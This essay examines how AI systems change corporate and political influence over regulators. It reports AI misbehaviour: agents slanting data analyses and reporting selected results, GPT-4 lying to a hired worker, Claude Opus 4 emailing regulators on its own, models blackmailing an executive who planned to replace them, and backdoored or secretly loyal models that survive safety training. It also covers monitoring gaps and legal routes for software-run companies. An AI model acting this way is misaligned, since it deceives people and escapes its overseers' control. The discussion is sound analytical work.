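An AI system could now do most of the analysis and drafting for a study like the one the tobacco companies funded on Japanese couples. But it could not lend the paper a scientist's reputation, or stop an original investigator such as Eiji Yano from checking the data.

Most methods of influence combine some of six inputs: money, expert labour, hidden knowledge, a credible human representative, personal relationships and legal standing. AI makes expert labour much cheaper but helps less with the others. In the table, an AI system is acting alone if it pursues a political aim nobody gave it, using the accounts and tools it already has. "Yes" means that nothing obvious prevents the use of the method, whether or not it would change a decision.

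| Method | Main inputs | Open to an AI system alone? | Open to an operator with AI? | What depends on human traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sharing | Labour | Yes, if it can post or send messages | Yes, very cheaply | A messenger whom officials trust |
| Biased production | Labour, data, money | Only with public data | Yes | Named authors; patients and laboratories for new data |
| Industrial selection | Money, relationships | No | Yes, but AI adds little | Sincere researchers with reputations |
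| Long technical comments | Expert labour | Yes, where nobody checks identity | Yes | Little |
| Astroturfing | Labour, names | Only with invented or stolen names | Yes | The consent of real residents |
| Lobbying through connections | Relationships, expertise | No | For preparation | Trust built over years |
| Promised jobs | Money, relationships | No | Yes, but AI adds little | Nearly everything |
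| Strategic litigation | Money, legal standing | No | For drafting and research | A party with a claim, and a licensed lawyer |
| Withholding evidence | Hidden knowledge | Perhaps, within its own work | Yes, with fewer insiders | The silence of those who know |
| Advising officials | Expert labour, trust | Only if officials already use it | Yes, especially for developers | An official's willingness to rely on it |

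Campaigns have already used services that offer AI for comments and letters. The evidence about AI systems acting alone comes mostly from laboratory tests, few of which involved politics.

### Searching data for a wanted result

A company can often get a favourable study from existing data. Analysts have to decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, so one dataset can support several answers. Trying many analyses and reporting only one that gives the desired result, known as p-hacking, used to take a lot of skilled work.

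In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether AI agents would slant an analysis without being instructed to. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short statement of what it believed and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

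AI agents assigned opposite beliefs often reached opposite conclusions. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as they chose what to try next. The results they reported were closer to their assigned beliefs than the average result of their last round.

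An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human reviewers found none in 31 of a sample of 40. This is a fairly loose test because the human reviewers often disagreed, but they saw about as much detail as a reader of a published paper would. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a company could buy a thousand for about $1,680.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found less bias when they gave two agents the same immigration question. A stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. Claude Code reached the new verdict by leaving out the rule for how many significant results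 count as support, so a reader who looked only at the estimates would not have been misled.

The two studies may disagree about stated beliefs because their designs differed. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single result, which gave its belief more chance to affect the outcome, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates from each run. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models. Other work suggests that bias can enter in several ways. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that agents with certain personas searched through analyses and overclaimed far more often than other agents. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents interpreted the same election figures differently depending on whether the figures supposedly came from the United States or Venezuela. An official who asks an agent for a neutral analysis could therefore get a slanted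 one without anyone intending it.

Models refuse some requests. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two agents rejected direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. The agents complied when the request presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. Such refusals may stop a careless operator, but a determined one could probably get around them.

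Balani and Panda tested a request closer to manufactured doubt. They gave a model summaries of invented results and told it to look only for flaws. When the summary showed a real effect, the model cast unjustified doubt on it in 29 of 30 answers, compared with none of 30 after a neutral request. The model questioned things like the sample size but did not make up a contrary result.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. All 30 answers concerned one summary, a request for nothing but criticism will produce criticism, and some of the criticisms may have been fair. The AI judge that scored the answers also gave nearly all of them two contradictory marks, one for reaching the wrong conclusion and one for reaching the right conclusion in the wrong tone.

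### Why cheap small studies matter

In the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, a propagandist who pays for research does best with many small studies, but someone has to design, analyse and write up each one. Suppose the propagandist can afford 1,000 patients at $100 each. Splitting them into 100 studies gives about 79 surplus failures to publish, while ten larger studies give about eight. The table shows what each surplus failure costs before and after AI reduces the price of the expert work.

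| Expert work per study | Cost per surplus failure, 100 studies of ten patients | Cost per surplus failure, ten studies of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $26,600 | $37,500 |
| $200 | $1,500 | $12,800 |

Cheaper expert work helps the propagandist in both cases, but much more when the studies are small. Studies that use public data have no patients to pay for.

Something like this has happened with NHANES, a US government health survey whose data anyone can download. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge in papers that each link one factor to one health condition. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that Suchak and colleagues counted four such papers a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early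 October. Suchak and colleagues suspected that the increase came from AI tools and from paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts and sell them to researchers.

Such papers often do not correct for the number of possible links. If a survey covers 100 factors and 50 diseases, there are 5,000 possible pairs, and about 250 will look significant by chance even if none is real. A company could choose among the published results without paying for any of them. But paper mills sell publications to people who want them for their careers, and none of these articles shows a company using such papers to influence a regulator.

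Journals and preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, are struggling with the number of submissions. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv, the largest server for physics and computer science, received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That last month, it also received almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. A company with 50 employees could get around the limit the same way, an option that a scientist working alone wouldn't have.

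SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that returned a paper unread because the journal had too few reviewers. Growth in the number of papers means each one gets less scrutiny, but it does not measure growth in bad papers, because AI also helps people do good research faster.

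### Cheap checking

AI can also make it easier to check published research. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents matched every figure in a published study when they had its original code. With only a description of the methods, they matched almost none exactly, although they got the sign and significance right about 70% to 80% of the time. How well agents can check a study therefore depends heavily on whether researchers release their code.

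Miao and colleagues propose a check for selective reporting. AI agents run many reasonable analyses of the same data and record all the results, so anyone can see how unusual the published result is. They define the m-value as the share of analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. In the immigration study done by human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range of the agents' results. Some teams may have picked striking results, but they may also have used sound methods that the agents rarely tried. If the agents share a bias, it will also skew the range.

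When researchers use a language model to label their data, they can p-hack by adjusting the prompt. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers commit to using a model that has not been released yet. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* recommends watching for sudden jumps in the number of similar papers that use public datasets, because investigating papers one by one is slow.

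In the propagandist model, a check like the m-value would help by showing the policymaker how many other results were possible. It works against a company that picks one analysis of public data, but not against one that keeps data to itself, or against industrial selection.

### Comments and legal briefs

A company could use a model to send an agency a thousand different technical objections, whereas a thousand copies of one letter give the agency only one argument to answer. If each objection took two hours to answer, one person would need about a year to answer them all. The agency could use AI to sort them, but it may lose in court if it overlooks the one that matters, and the company loses nothing if the other 999 are worthless.

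Court briefs are easier to control than public comments because a lawyer has to sign them. In 2023 a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Submitting a worthless comment carries no similar penalty, although knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime. An agency could copy the courts by limiting the length of comments or by asking commenters to name someone who vouches for the facts.

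### Trust, careers and votes

Former Senate aides who become lobbyists lose revenue when their senator leaves office, which suggests that better analysis does not replace a connection. A lobbyist who lies to a legislator risks losing the friendship and the income that depends on it. An AI system has no comparable stake, but its operator does, which is one reason an official might trust a company's model only as much as they trust the company.

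A promise of a later job works only if the employer is likely to survive and the job is worth having. AI may slightly weaken this method if lobbying firms need fewer analysts, although they will still want people with connections. Scientific reputation is also hard to automate, because an expert witness has to swear an oath, answer hostile questions and risk their career. That may change somewhat. In 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts proposed admitting some machine-generated evidence without an expert if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony.

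AI can find angry voters and help them write to Congress, but it cannot vote. Automation may even reduce a company's political influence, because letters from its workers impress congressional staff, and a company that replaces workers with software has fewer people to write them.

### What the law lets an AI system do

Under US law, an AI system is not a person. It cannot own property or sue, and appeals courts have refused to recognise one as an inventor or an author. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 that company law offers a way round this. A person would set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraw as its last member. The company could then own property, sign contracts and sue, with no human in charge.

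Other lawyers doubt that this would work. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks the founding agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replies that courts would not read the laws in a way legislators never intended. No court appears to have ruled on this.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that governments would find it hard to stop companies controlled by software. States and countries compete for registration fees, so a company banned in one place can register in another. Outsiders often cannot tell who controls a company, so they would not notice if no person did. He expected these companies to do best in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter software.

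Since 2022, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws probably would not prevent Bayern's scheme, because the company is the legal person and the program only directs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to preventing the scheme, because it would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

Even a valid company of this kind would soon need people. A company must appear in federal court through a licensed lawyer, and only humans can get a licence. US banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open its account. The company could use cryptocurrency instead of a bank account, but it would still need a lawyer in court. For now, an AI system could sue a regulator only if it persuaded or paid a human to help.

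Filing a public comment requires much less legal standing. Many agencies accept anonymous comments, so software could file an objection that no person had read. A company could then rely on the agency's failure to answer that objection.

Federal lobbying law has a different gap. It defines a lobbyist as an individual, so software cannot be one, and it excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. For a company's own employee, the client is the employer. With AI, an employee who used to spend two days a week on lobbying letters and briefings might spend only two hours, and no longer count as a lobbyist while sending more material than before. Nay asked in 2023 how disclosure law should deal with AI lobbying and left the question open.

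### Hired people and secrets

An operator can hire people who have most of the traits that AI lacks. A company whose strategy comes from a model can hire a senator's former aide to present it, a professor to sign a study and a law firm to sue. An AI system with access to money might do some of this hiring itself. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on an online job site to solve a puzzle designed to block bots. The test shows that a model can deceive someone it hires, but researchers helped GPT-4 contact the worker, so the test doesn't show that a model could run a campaign.

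Each person who learns the purpose of the work may reveal it, so a secret is easier to keep with a smaller staff. If, for illustration, 100 people know a company's secret and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in any year, about four will talk over 40 years, roughly as in the tobacco industry, and the chance that nobody talks is 2%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, that chance rises to 67%. A company can also hide its purpose from the people it hires, as the broadband campaign did with layers of contractors, but then it has less control over what they do.

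Some checks would remain if AI replaced staff. A court can order a company to hand over the records its AI systems leave, as one did with the output of OpenAI's models. A company that expects this may delete the records or never keep them. Models may also report their operators. In tests before its release in May 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. An operator with something to hide could choose a model that does not do this. Honest operators also have reason to dislike such reporting, since a model may misread the evidence.

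The documents might also become less revealing. Akselrad and Proctor use the word "eavescasting" for memos that people write with a future court case in mind. A model could rewrite every internal memo this way at almost no cost, and historians would then find few admissions even in a huge archive.

### Advising the officials themselves

Lobbyists have to get an official's attention, but officials now ask AI systems for advice themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for a dollar. This resembles the free help that Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists giving their allies, except that it goes to opponents too. A low price is also an ordinary way to win customers, so the offers do not show that either company tried to influence policy.

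An adviser can mislead without arguing for anything, simply by leaving things out. An official who asks a model to summarize 10,000 comments will not see what it omitted. Velez and colleagues found that an assistant's covert hints hardly changed people's opinions. However, their assistant argued about a familiar subject, while a summary may be an official's only source on an unfamiliar one. No published experiment seems to have tested how such omissions affect officials making real decisions.

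Many offices may also rely on the same model. Suppose 50 offices each have a human adviser with a 10% chance of overlooking a particular risk. If their mistakes are independent, at least one adviser will almost certainly notice it. If the offices all use a single model that also has a 10% chance of overlooking the risk, and it makes the same mistake in every office, there is a 10% chance that nobody notices.

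A developer can change what its model tells all its users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so odd. The change would have been much harder to notice if Grok had only stopped mentioning one kind of study.

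Used well, AI advisers could reduce companies' information advantage. An agency with few staff could read everything a company sends, compare it with what the company told investors and ask better questions. In Agrell and Gautier's model, an agency that can do better research itself also gets more accurate studies from the firm. But when the agency regulates AI developers, its best AI adviser may come from one of the companies it is investigating.

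### What developers know about their own models

An AI developer knows things about its models that outsiders can't easily find out, including how it trained them, what they did in internal tests and how well its monitoring works. Casper and colleagues give the early example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions behind it, so other developers and regulators could learn little from the incident.

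In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a rare view of this gap when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

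An official who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. That does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since it may have had security reasons to withhold the examples, and it let METR see them. METR was also unsure that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Part of the problem may be that the developer does not know how high the risk is either, which is harder to fix than withheld information.

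Three states have passed laws requiring some disclosure from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state had required such audits.

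A regulator can learn from published plans what a company intends to do, but not what its tests found. Incident reports help only if the company recognises an incident and admits it. DuPont also had a legal duty to report. Audits address the problem that Dye described, because an auditor can find out whether a silent company has results to hide. But auditors need deep access. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while one that could only talk to the model failed.

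It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors sometimes rechecked their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A state that lets AI developers pick their own auditors should expect worse results than one that assigns them.

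In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) objects to technology-specific laws. He argues that the largest companies tend to shape such laws to protect themselves, and that long-standing general law, such as fraud and injury law, can deal with new technologies. New York's law avoids part of Dickinson's first objection by applying only to large developers. General law also has a weakness here, because people can sue over an injury only if they know about it and can trace it to someone. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies only after forty years.

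### Operators' aims and AI systems' own aims

All documented uses of AI by campaigns so far have been for human clients. In its simulations of models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model follows a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues aims of its own. The simulations include cases of both, but the researchers were looking for them, so the results do not show how often either happens in ordinary use.

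Blackmail is the simulated behaviour closest to political influence. In tests Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers read a fictional company's email and found that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. A model with access to an official's email could in principle do the same, but the tests used an invented inbox with one obvious secret, which is very different from a campaign to change a law.

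*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that does not require any AI system to seek power. Governments serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions can more easily ignore people's interests. Wealth from AI can then shape laws and culture, which speeds up the process. Nay described a milder version for lobbying, in which firms gradually review less of what their software sends, and laws drift away from what citizens want.

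On this view, the human traits that limit AI today protect people only as long as institutions need people. Oil-dependent countries are a rough comparison, since their governments rely less on taxing citizens and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so people who still have votes and courts may be able to keep both even if the economy needs their work less. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why the process could happen but don't measure how far it has gone.

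*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, is about how a few people could deliberately use AI to seize power. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have failed because these people refused. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces that obey one leader, models with secret loyalties, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. A secret loyalty would be especially useful in a model that advises officials. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that they could train hidden behaviour into a model and that standard safety training did not remove it. Nobody has found a secretly loyal model in a government, but the Anthropic research suggests finding one would be hard.

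### Would rival systems restore the balance?

Cheaper labour should help poor groups more than rich ones, because the rich could already afford the old price. Nay thought AI might make some lobbying affordable for nonprofits and ordinary citizens. An environmental group that once had to drop out of a long rulemaking could now have a model read the whole file, which would weaken the information capture Wagner describes.

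Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker who isn't very sophisticated can reach the right answer by listening to interested parties, if their interests conflict strongly enough and they know the relevant facts. Each party has a reason to reveal what the others leave out. So AI should help restore balance in disputes over public data, such as whether a published study used an unusual analysis.

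It should help much less when only one side has the facts. DuPont's blood data was not in public files, so no rival could have found it there and told the EPA, however fast it read. Wealth also remains unequal, and it still pays for the connections and lawsuits that AI does not replace. An AI developer may gladly expose a weakness in a competitor's model, but it has little reason to report one that its own model shares.
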